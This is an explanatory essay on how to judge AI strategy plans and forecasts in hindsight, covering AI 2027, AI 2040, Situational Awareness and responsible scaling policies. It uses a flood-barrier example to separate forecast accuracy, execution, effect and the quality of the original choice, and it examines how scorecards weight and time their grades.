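# Pitfalls in judging AI strategy plans by hindsight

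## What it means to judge a plan for the arrival of advanced AI

A transition plan is a published proposal for what some actors, such as governments, AI companies, research funders or one laboratory acting alone, should do so that the arrival of very capable AI goes well. Researchers, companies and advocacy groups have written such plans since the 2010s, and by 2026 many are old enough to compare with events. The comparison is hard because the result alone is not enough to tell why a plan disappointed. The plan may have relied on wrong predictions, nobody may have followed it, it may have had no effect even though people followed it, or it may have been unlucky.

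The plans cover quite different subjects. In *AI 2040*, which the research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the governments of the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of its six writers, explained in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is mostly about sharing the gains, and proposes a public wealth fund and a four-day working week, among other measures. Other plans cover a single company. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, has had a responsible scaling policy (RSP) since 2023, a published commitment to tie further development to safety measures at set capability levels.

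Nearly all of these plans use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can, and superintelligence is AI that does such work far better than people. Exact definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as being significantly more capable in all areas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) requires superintelligence to do any cognitive work at a level far beyond humans, so a system that fell short on one task would not qualify. OpenAI's test for superintelligence, as The Decoder reported it, is whether AI outperforms the smartest humans even when AI helps them.

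Some forecasters define advanced AI by its consequences instead of comparing it with people. They use the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. A prediction such as "AGI by 2027" can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another, and the person judging it often gets to choose the definition.

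### Forecasts, scenarios and counterfactuals

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario describes one way events could unfold, with or without a probability attached. Convergence Analysis, an organisation that works on AI strategy, describes a scenario as a set of values for uncertain features of the world, such as how soon transformative AI comes and how hard it is to make safe. Three possible arrival times and three levels of difficulty make nine scenarios. A planner can ask how a strategy would fare in each without believing that any particular one will happen.

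In practice people mix up scenarios and forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. They offered this scenario as a forecast, calling it their best guess and saying that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. But 2027 was only the single year they thought most likely for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of existing, were somewhat later, and they added a note saying so in November 2025.

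In *AI 2040*, by contrast, the group calls its plan a recommendation, not a prediction. If Washington and Beijing never agree to a delay, that will not show that the recommendation was wrong, just as a patient who keeps smoking does not show that the doctor was wrong to tell him to stop. But the group also thinks its plan is plausible enough to aim for, which is a forecast that events can count against. Most transition plans likewise base their advice on forecasts that readers have to infer.

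A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. One example in *AI 2040* is that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so evaluators have to estimate it. For a job-training scheme, they can compare people who got a place with similar people who did not. Much of the difficulty in judging transition plans arises because a treaty on superintelligence would affect the whole world, leaving no comparison group.

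### Four questions inside one verdict

Judgments of plans and forecasts about AI are now common. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, is an assessment of *AI 2027* by two of the people who wrote it. The researcher Richard Ngo published a retrospective on the field of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* is one of the replies. *Have we already lost?* (2026) gives a safety researcher's reasons for growing pessimism about a plan from 2024.

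When someone says that a plan failed, or that it has aged well, the remark could be an answer to any of these:

- Were the forecasts in the plan accurate?
- Did the actors carry the plan out?
- Did it have the intended effect?
- Was it a good choice, given what people could know at the time?

Professional policy evaluators routinely separate some of these questions. The UK government's central guidance on evaluation, the *Magenta Book* (2026), distinguishes process evaluation (how did delivery go?), impact evaluation (what difference did the policy make, compared with what would have happened without it?) and value-for-money evaluation (was it a good use of resources?). Process and impact evaluation correspond closely to the questions about execution and effect. Value-for-money evaluation resembles the question about choice, but it uses the policy's actual costs and benefits. British officials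 use a different term, appraisal, for weighing the options before anyone commits to one. The guidance has no evaluation type for forecasting, probably because few domestic policies depend on a prediction as contested as the date of AGI.

The four answers can conflict, as in this made-up example. Engineers in a river town estimate a 40 percent chance of a serious flood in the next ten years, which would do $50 million of damage. The council has three options. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $20 million (40 percent of $50 million). A warning system costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of the damage, so its expected cost is $17 million ($1 million plus 40 percent of $40 million). A barrier costs $8 million and, according to the engineers, would keep the water out entirely. The council builds the barrier.

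Suppose that ten dry years follow. Opponents of the barrier say that the council wasted $8 million, and in one sense they are right, because the town would be $8 million richer without it. But the engineers had thought a dry decade slightly more likely than a wet one. A forecaster who had put the chance of a flood at 5 percent would now look a little better than the engineers, though a single decade is weak evidence. Given a 40 percent chance of losing $50 million, building the barrier was by far the cheapest option.

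Other things could have happened in those ten years, and each history gives a different set of answers.

| What happened | Accurate forecast? | Did the town carry out the plan? | Intended effect? | Good choice at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flood comes | One decade can hardly tell | Yes | No, there was no water to keep out | Yes |
| The builder stops a metre short, and a flood pours over the top | Fits, since the flood came | No | No | Yes |
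| A regional authority builds a dam upstream; after heavy rain the river stays within its banks | Too high, since it left out the dam | Yes | No, the dam did the work | Depends on whether the council could have known about the dam |
| The engineers had said 1 percent, the council built anyway, and a flood comes | Looks poor, though rare things do happen | Yes | Yes, it saved $50 million | No |

The council in the bottom row spent $8 million to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. It made the worst decision in the table but got the best result, and its voters will very likely thank it. Where the builder stopped short of the engineers' design, people may conclude that barriers do not work, although nobody has tried that design. People can easily make the same mistake about AI, because many transition plans ask governments to do things that they then do not do.

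The case with the dam is difficult because the barrier appears to have worked. The town voted for the barrier, workers finished it, and the streets stayed dry through heavy rain. Only someone who asks how high the river would have risen without the dam will notice that the barrier contributed nothing.

To fill in the column on effects, we also have to assume that everyone agrees on what the builders intended. If the council wanted cheaper insurance for the riverside shops as well as dry streets, the barrier may have been worth building even in a decade without floods. People often dispute the aims of AI plans. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that when he helped to develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, many critics thought the aim was a voluntary pause in AI development and called it unrealistic. He says a pause was never a core goal. He wanted to push companies to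 work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. Someone who judges RSPs by whether they produced a pause will disagree with someone who judges them by Karnofsky's goals, even if both accept the same facts.

Anthropic's own review has a related weakness. In a single February 2026 post, the company listed what it had hoped its RSP would achieve and graded how well each hope was met. Readers have to check for themselves whether it held those hopes in 2023.

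### Judging beforehand and judging afterwards

Deciding whether the council chose well calls for a judgement beforehand, or *ex ante* as economists call it, which uses only what people could know when they chose the plan. The questions about forecasts, execution and effects call for a judgement afterwards, or *ex post*, which uses what happened later. "Beforehand" refers to the evidence, not the date of the verdict, so a historian can judge a council of 1950 *ex ante* if she manages to leave out the floods of 1960.

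Which kind of judgement is needed depends on its purpose. For praise and blame, it is mainly the judgement beforehand. It would be unfair to punish the council for ten dry years, and the council that ignored its engineers and got lucky doesn't deserve admiration for its wisdom, even if the town is glad to have the barrier. The standard is what people could have known, which is stricter than what they did know. If the dam was in the regional authority's published plans and nobody at the town hall looked, the council deserves some blame.

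Deciding whom to trust takes many results, because a single outcome may be due to luck and is weak evidence of skill. *AI 2027* made concrete predictions with this use in mind, in the hope that they would let people see years later who had been right. It also cited its writers' past results as credentials. One had written a scenario in August 2021 that got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, and another ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

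The record of *AI 2027* is reasonable evidence of how well its writers forecast, but weaker evidence of how well they advise. An engineer can estimate the chance of a flood correctly and still recommend a barrier on the wrong bank. A reader who trusts the advice in *AI 2040* because the forecasts in *AI 2027* impressed them is relying on a record of a different skill.

Choosing the next plan is different because the town should use everything it now knows. It should take the dam into account when deciding whether to raise the barrier, regardless of whether anyone was at fault for missing it earlier. After a dry decade, it also shouldn't conclude that the barrier was pointless and can be left to crumble. The $8 million is already spent, so the council should weigh the cost of upkeep against the chance of a flood in the next ten years, which is still about 40 percent if the river and the climate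 are much as they were.

These purposes can conflict. The UK government gives learning and accountability as the two main reasons to evaluate anything, and admits that balancing them can be difficult. People who expect blame for a mistake have a motive to hide it, and then nobody learns from it. Karnofsky thinks it is bad to make people afraid to admit mistakes and reluctant to change what is not working, and he sees some of that in how people treat RSPs. He works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, so he has a stake in the changes being judged leniently. Someone who relied on the old commitments may reasonably want an explanation of why Anthropic dropped them before talking about lessons.

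Part of the conflict goes away if planners prepare for the evaluation in advance. The UK guidance advises officials to plan the evaluation while designing the policy, to state exactly what the policy should change and how they will measure it, and to collect baseline data before the policy begins. The town could do the same in an afternoon by writing down the 40 percent, the three options with their costs, and what it wanted the barrier for. Anyone judging the council ten years later, for blame or for lessons, would then not have to reconstruct its reasons from memory.

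## Plans that depend on a scenario

The river town's barrier was worth buying at a 40 percent chance of a flood but would not have been at 1 percent. Most advice about advanced AI similarly depends on the state of the world, but some planners admit this more openly than others, which affects what can count as evidence against their plans.

Some plans are explicitly conditional, meaning they state that they apply only if something happens. For example, a town might have a rule that the police close the river road if the water rises above two metres. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A summer of low water is no evidence against the road rule. The rule would look bad if the river rose above two metres and closing the road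 trapped people on the wrong side. It would also look bad if cars were already floating at one and a half metres, because the town would have set the threshold too high.

Some advice depends on an assumption without saying so. "Build the barrier" makes sense only if a flood is reasonably likely, but it doesn't state that condition. If the assumption turns out to be false, that counts against the plan, because the planner told people to act without warning them what the advice relied on. How much it counts depends on whether the planner could have known. Sometimes the planner argues for the assumption at length in the same document and leaves out only a sentence telling readers to drop the advice if the assumption fails.

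A hedge should be tolerable whichever scenario happens, so a planner can't defend one by saying that its scenario never came. For example, the town could buy the low fields by the river and turn them into a park, which would hold floodwater in a wet decade and be pleasant in a dry one. It would count against the park if it did real harm in any scenario the planner claimed to cover, or if a cheaper option worked as well in all of them.

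Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, as Convergence Analysis describes it, is close to a hedge. Anthropic considered that making AI safe might be easy, moderately hard or close to impossible, and it chose to research both techniques for making systems safer and ways of telling how safe they are. If safety is close to impossible, the techniques will fail, but the measurements should help Anthropic convince others of the danger. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a workshop with a similar purpose, where 46 people from AI labs, unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 in either case.

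Hedges, or plans meant to work in many futures, tend to be vague. *AI 2040* asks people to work out competing plans in as much detail as its own because, as *Additional research for Plan A* explains, most proposals stay abstract to fit many futures, so nobody has explored their trade-offs in even one. It is also impossible to check a hedge against every future. Convergence Analysis cites a list of 14 uncertain features of the AI transition that gives more than 15 million combinations. Some documents give no advice at all. British officials can use the scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for planning, but a note says the scenarios are not a statement of policy. Events can therefore show that they were unhelpful, but not that they were bad advice.

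### Insurance that looks wasted

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve a $50 billion loss that has a 10 percent chance of happening. The measure saves $25 billion one time in ten, so its expected benefit is $2.5 billion, two and a half times its cost.

| | No disaster (90%) | Disaster (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| With the measure | 1 | 26 | 3.5 |

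The measure is a good purchase, but it hardly ever looks like one in hindsight. In nine histories out of ten, the buyer ends up 1 poorer than a neighbour who did nothing. In the tenth, the buyer loses 26, and the newspapers will report that loss rather than the larger one the measure prevented.

A critic can still show that the measure was a bad purchase. It was worth its price if the chance of the disaster was above 4 percent, because 4 percent of 25 is 1. The critic could argue that people at the time had good reason to put the chance below that, or that the measure would have done much less than its sellers said. At a 10 percent chance, though, it only has to cut the loss by a fifth to pay for itself.

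The absence of a disaster is weak evidence about which side is right. Suppose a critic puts the chance of disaster in a given decade at 1 percent, a defender puts it at 10 percent, and an onlooker finds them equally credible. A decade without a disaster had a 99 percent chance of happening if the critic is right and a 90 percent chance if the defender is. After one such decade, the onlooker should still give the defender about a 48 percent chance of being right, down from 50. It would take about 24 such decades in a row to make the critic ten times as credible as the defender. A town judging its flood risk can use records from other rivers, but there are no other arrivals of superintelligence to compare.

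An evaluator is better placed when there are many measures of the same kind. Ten unrelated ones would cost 10 and save 25 on average. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the ten disasters strikes, and one is enough to repay the cost of all ten measures. In the other 35 percent of cases, the whole set will look like a waste. A government or a large research funder can judge its small precautions this way, but not a treaty on superintelligence.

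### Forecasts whose condition never came

The reverse error is to credit a plan because its scenario came true. Suppose the engineers warned of a flood and recommended the barrier, the council did nothing, and the flood came. The engineers were right about the flood, and the town clearly needed some protection. But whether it needed this barrier is as uncertain as before, because the barrier was never built. It might have leaked or sent the flood into the next village.

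Forecasters score a conditional forecast, such as "if A happens, the chance of B is 80 percent", only if A happens. Under the Brier score, a common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if B happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent gets a penalty of 0.04 if B happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

A forecast that is void because its condition never occurred shouldn't count as correct. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, but a forecaster who used that rule could build a perfect record from conditions that never hold.

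Some of these forecasts will probably never be scored, including one about the plan in *AI 2040*. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Eli Lifland, one of the plan's writers, estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if governments attempt the plan from early 2029. Five of the writers put the chance that the plan happens at between 3 and 15 percent. By their estimates, there is an 85 to 97 percent chance that the plan won't happen and Lifland's forecast can't be scored.

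Even a conditional forecast that scores well is only indirect evidence for advice. The forecast "If governments sign a treaty, the chance of disaster is 20 percent" applies to worlds where governments sign one, perhaps because a frightening accident has already brought them together or because they got on well to begin with. A planner wants to know what a treaty would achieve if someone brought it about in our world, and the forecast could be accurate without answering that question.

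### Evidence about a plan nobody has tried

If nobody has tried a plan, people can still rehearse it, study times when something like the scenario it depends on partly occurred, or study similar cases elsewhere.

Rehearsals are good at finding contradictions in a plan. The AI Futures Project prepared *AI 2040* with tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved and react to each other's moves. It regards writing the scenario out in detail as another test. Séb Krier, a critic who used to work for the UK government, objects that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that designing a coherent one is very hard, and that the writers often had to drop ideas they liked because they conflicted with other parts of the plan. Both points can be right, since a coherent plan may still fail because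 real governments don't behave like the players, who have nothing at stake and follow rules that the designers chose.

If a plan's scenario partly happens, we get better evidence about how the plan would work. If the river rises halfway up the barrier, the town learns whether the lower half leaks. If Washington and Beijing each let foreign inspectors into a few data centres, people would learn something about whether inspections work. This evidence is weaker when the stakes in the full scenario are much higher, because a government that tolerates inspectors when little depends on them may throw them out when superintelligence is a month away. It also matters whether carrying out only part of a plan would help. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040* and thinks it is reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation because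 verification and openness would achieve a lot by themselves.

Similar past cases are the easiest evidence to find, but they are also the easiest to misread. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and fell apart after thirty years, as evidence of how long a deal might last. Nuclear deterrence also looks like a close match for the scheme in *AI 2040*, where each side puts its data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal broke down. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction. But Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the comparison points the other way. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. By the same logic, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because America would then destroy China's, so a country that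 broke the deal might go unpunished. The history of deterrence is therefore some reason to doubt the scheme.

### *Situational Awareness* and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and forecast that companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters and that the United States and China would enter an AI arms race. He recommended that AI labs guard their algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) like state secrets. He also expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which he called The Project and considered necessary.

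Several people have since graded the essay. One scorecard from mid-2026 rates three of its eight predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The three on track are that more computing power and better algorithms would together multiply effective compute about tenfold a year, that models would overtake college graduates at office work by 2025 or 2026, and that investment would climb towards a trillion dollars. Investment has run ahead of his projection. These forecasts are about how fast AI improves and how much money goes into it, so citing them in favour of locking down the labs or starting a government project is the reverse error.

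The advice on secrecy relies on different predictions. One of them, marked wrong in the scorecard, is that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade and leave the United States with a lasting lead built on secret methods. By mid-2026 the best models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen were about three to six months behind the leading closed ones and far cheaper. If a rival can download nearly the same capability within months, locking up the weights only delays it. Some readers think "wrong" is too harsh, because the best models did stay closed and investors who put huge sums into the companies that make them evidently expect an advantage to last. But a company can profit from being first even if others soon catch up, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument about national power depends on others not catching up.

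People also disagree about whether there is a race at all. Sceptics argued in 2026 that Chinese labs were mostly distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs), that China had not produced a competitive chip, and that nobody had caught the Chinese state stealing model weights. Cheap imitation might even make a race unnecessary. Others answered that Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, even allowing for distillation, which counts somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour. But they too saw little sign of a national push, because Chinese spending was tiny next to American spending and Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help its own manufacturer Huawei, as if AI chips were an ordinary industry. The sceptics' weakest point is about theft, since successful espionage usually stays secret for years.

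Richard Ngo objects to the race assumption for another reason. He thinks that plans that take a race for granted, including *AI 2040*, make it look like the default and make restraint look naive. According to Zvi, Thomas Larsen, the lead writer of *AI 2040*, answers that people in Washington think and talk about AI as a race and a plan has to acknowledge that. Zvi agrees, although he has disliked the framing for years. Larsen's answer is a reason to mention the race in a document for officials, but it isn't evidence that China is racing.

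Part of the disagreement comes from the word "race". Chinese and American companies are plainly competing, but a Chinese government sprint towards superintelligence is a much stronger claim, and the facts that people cited in 2026 did not establish it. The case for The Project depends on something like that stronger claim, while the case for better security at the labs doesn't, because criminals and terrorists could also misuse stolen weights. So the failure of Aschenbrenner's race forecast weakens his advice on security much less than his advice on a government project. He didn't point out this difference, although it would have taken only a sentence or two.

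### The published assumptions of *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* has a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", which spells out much of what Aschenbrenner left to the reader. The AI Futures Project wrote it partly to separate its descriptions from its advice. One political assumption, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, is that the United States acts in the best interests of itself and the world while China behaves as it would in real life. Scott Alexander, who helped with the text, calls the result a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

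Other assumptions are technical. Under the plan, the two countries stop improving AI software for a time but go on building data centres. In the supplement, Larsen argues that the building is a good idea only if secret AI projects are a serious enough concern that scaling quickly has big benefits, and if verification and mutually assured compute destruction are both reliable.

Davidson's article considers what would happen if the deal collapsed. On the plan's own figures, total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The article estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times faster than without the plan (5 × 5), and in 2040 about 600 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). An explosion that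 would have taken a year would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033, or less than a day after one in 2040. The world would then be worse off than if nobody had tried the plan.

How much this matters depends on a further scenario. Davidson says that if an uncontrolled explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one adds little harm. But if the ordinary course of events would bring no such explosion and a 10 percent risk of extinction, the stockpile of computers could create a new danger. He leans towards starting with the opposite policy, a ban on new computing capacity combined with slow improvement of software. This is partly because a government can add data centres later if software proves hard to make safe, but will be very reluctant to destroy data centres it has already paid for.

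The writers also publish a fallback, Plan S, which is a full halt to building more capable AI for at least a few years. They say people should prefer it if they think a deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early on would do little for safety. They prefer Plan A because they expect a full halt to collapse within a decade or so. They would change their minds if someone discovered a new design that needed perhaps a thousandth of the computing power. Secret projects would then become far more dangerous, and the writers think something like Plan S would probably be the best response.

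In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the main fault is that the scenario simply assumes the political change on which its policy depends, even though it is supposed to stress-test that policy. He cites the scenario's own estimate of a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3 to 15 percent chance that the plan happens at all, that leaves roughly a 2 to 8 percent chance that a deal starts and lasts a decade without collapse or serious impairment.

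Kokotajlo argues that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. This does not answer Friedman's complaint about the test, because the scenario leaves out the most likely way for the plan to fail. The writers do publish the odds, though, so readers can discount for this themselves. Krier complains that such stories blur description, prediction and advice, which is harder to fix. The writers concede in their reply that they wish they had done better on this. They blame the format, and add that most AI policy papers avoid the problem by making no real claims about the future.

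Listing a plan's assumptions can make the plan look less realistic. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to *AI 2040* was that too many unlikely things had to go right, which he took as a sign that the plan was unrealistic. He later decided that this only showed how hard the problem is. Aschenbrenner's plan also needed many things to go right, but he didn't list them, so they were harder to count.

### Who decides that a condition has been met

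A clear condition is of limited use if the people judging whether it has been met would prefer that it hadn't. Under OpenAI's charter, the typical trigger for helping a rival is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how likely the rival is to succeed. If it finds that the condition has been met, it has to stop competing.

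The same difficulty appears in *AI 2040* with far higher stakes. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to detect this within days and then choose to destroy the data centres, knowing that it would lose its own. Under the plan it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. Davidson expects leaders to hesitate, and a few days of hesitation might be enough for the cheating country to win. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems detect a violation and bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval, which many people will find alarming. That would remove leaders' motive to ignore a violation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry.

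When there is more time, planners can give the decision to someone else or fix the test in advance. Several AI companies could agree to slow down when an independent body finds that a model has passed a set score, and could agree that nobody may lower the standard without public notice. Graders can also commit in advance to what would change their verdicts. For example, the mid-2026 scorecard states that its verdict on open-source models would go back to "open" if the gap to the best closed models grew beyond about 18 months for two generations running.

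Nobody has agreed on such a test for the race with China, so defenders of The Project can always say that its condition has been or soon will be met, and critics can always deny it. The two sides could settle part of the argument by agreeing now on a figure, such as the level of Chinese state spending on computing power that would count as a sprint. They would also have to agree on who estimates that spending, since the Chinese government publishes only part of it.

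## What is counted in a scorecard, and when

Agreeing in advance on a figure for Chinese spending would settle one claim. A long plan or scenario contains dozens, and whoever grades it has to choose which ones to count, how to weight them and when to stop. *AI 2027* shows how much these choices matter. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered it as a forecast, not as advice, and filled it with dated numbers, so a grader can compare it with events. But between autumn 2025 and November 2026, people placed reality anywhere from well behind the scenario to five months ahead of it.

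### How the AI Futures Project grades its own scenario

The project's forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast, and speed up or slow down the rest of their forecast to match. They express the speed as a multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. If companies took twelve months to do what the scenario had them do in eight, the multiplier would be about 0.67.

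In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the *AI 2027* scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, 21 months of events take 32 months, which moves fully automated coding to December 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence to the middle of 2029. The project then pushed the two dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

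The project calculated the 65 percent by sorting its 15 numerical predictions into categories, averaging the scores within each category, and then averaging the category scores. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Suppose, for example, that all seven computing predictions are exactly on pace, and the other eight, in four categories of two, progress at 55 percent of the predicted pace. The average over the 15 predictions is then 76 percent, and the average over the five categories is 64 percent.

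The project prefers the lower figure, 65 percent, because it is less unsure about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a sensible reason, and choosing the method that gives the less flattering number counts in the project's favour. But a reader who thinks computing power drives everything else could also defend the 84 percent figure, which would put superintelligence in mid-2028, about a year sooner than 65 percent would.

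The forecast for one coding measure got two very different grades. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates their "time horizon", the length of coding task (measured by how long it takes a person) that they complete 80 percent of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the writers' forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in a discussion under *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user's running notes, that it was reasonable to judge them on the simplified curve they had published. That seems right for deciding how far to trust them, since readers saw that curve, but the corrected curve from their model is more useful for predicting what coding systems will do next year.

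The score also depends on the starting point. One of the weakest areas in February was "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up its makers' own software research. The writers had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Suppose they thought it started at 1.2 and would reach 1.5, when it actually rose from 1.0 to 1.2. That is two-thirds of the predicted gain if measured from the true start, but no gain if measured from the assumed one. The writers used their original starting estimate, which is the harsher option.

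The writers didn't expect a grade of 100 percent, so 65 percent is less poor than it sounds. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the story, suggested that readers think of it as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about an 80 percent chance that events would move more slowly. A pace somewhat below 1 fits that view better than a pace of exactly 1.

### Grades from different dates

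An early outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, came out after September 2025 and judged that the world was roughly one month behind the scenario after six months, or moving at about 83 percent of the predicted pace. But it covered predictions about the first few months after publication, which are normally the easiest to get right. The February grade was lower. As the scenario writers' estimates of AGI's arrival moved later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and never had been.

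In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added a note to its February post saying that, on preliminary analysis of newer data, the pace was closer to 75 percent. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures one includes and how one averages them. By then the project had also dropped from its list the mid-2025 predictions about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

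One of the benchmark predictions was badly off. The writers expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the August figure hard to compare with February's. Removing the benchmark predictions probably raised the average, and removing the computing predictions, most of which had been on schedule, may have lowered it.

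In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. They now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

This measures something different from the earlier grades, so it doesn't contradict them. A driver might plan to go 60 kilometres an hour until two o'clock and 100 after that. Traffic slows her down, and by one o'clock she has covered only two-thirds of the distance she planned to cover by then. Then the road clears and she speeds up to 100, an hour earlier than planned. She is behind on distance but ahead on speed. The February grade is like her distance, averaged over many measures that include company revenues and valuations, while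 the November figure is like her speed and covers only one company.

| When | Result | What the grader compared |
|---|---|---|
| After September 2025 | About one month behind | The scenario's earliest predictions |
| February 2026 | 65% of predicted pace | Categories of numerical predictions, up to the end of 2025 |
| July 2026 | About 75% | Numerical predictions with newer data |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | A revised list, averaged in several ways |
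| November 2026 | Five months ahead | The current speed-up that AI gives to research at Anthropic |

The November figure also has a narrower base, because it relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That report estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. At the bottom of that range, much or all of the five-month lead would disappear. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

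The result also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. In August, uplift still lagged behind the other items on the project's list, and even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4 percent. So the change is due in large part to what METR saw inside one company. Marcus's verdict now looks premature, although 2027 hasn't started and the writers may still be wrong.

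### Partial hits, vague claims and easy points

Graders who sort predictions into right and wrong have to decide what to do with the ones in between. An independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*, which one person has kept for about a year, lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Its owner combines the first three groups and reports that 27 of 53, or 51 percent, are doing well. Leaving out the 9 untestable predictions raises that to 61 percent, and leaving out the 13 emerging ones too raises it to 87 percent. Counting only the confirmed predictions, out of all 53, gives 26 percent.

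The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The score is 48 percent if partial hits get no credit and 57 percent if they get half credit. The treatment of partial hits matters more in some years than in others. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which gives 20 percent with no credit for partial hits, 45 percent with half credit and 70 percent with full credit.

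Deadlines have a similar effect. In 2018 the review predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The review's editors defend the strict deadline because a forecast without one can never be wrong. But a government that had prepared for a fight over chips in 2018 would have been glad of the warning, even though the forecast was scored as a miss.

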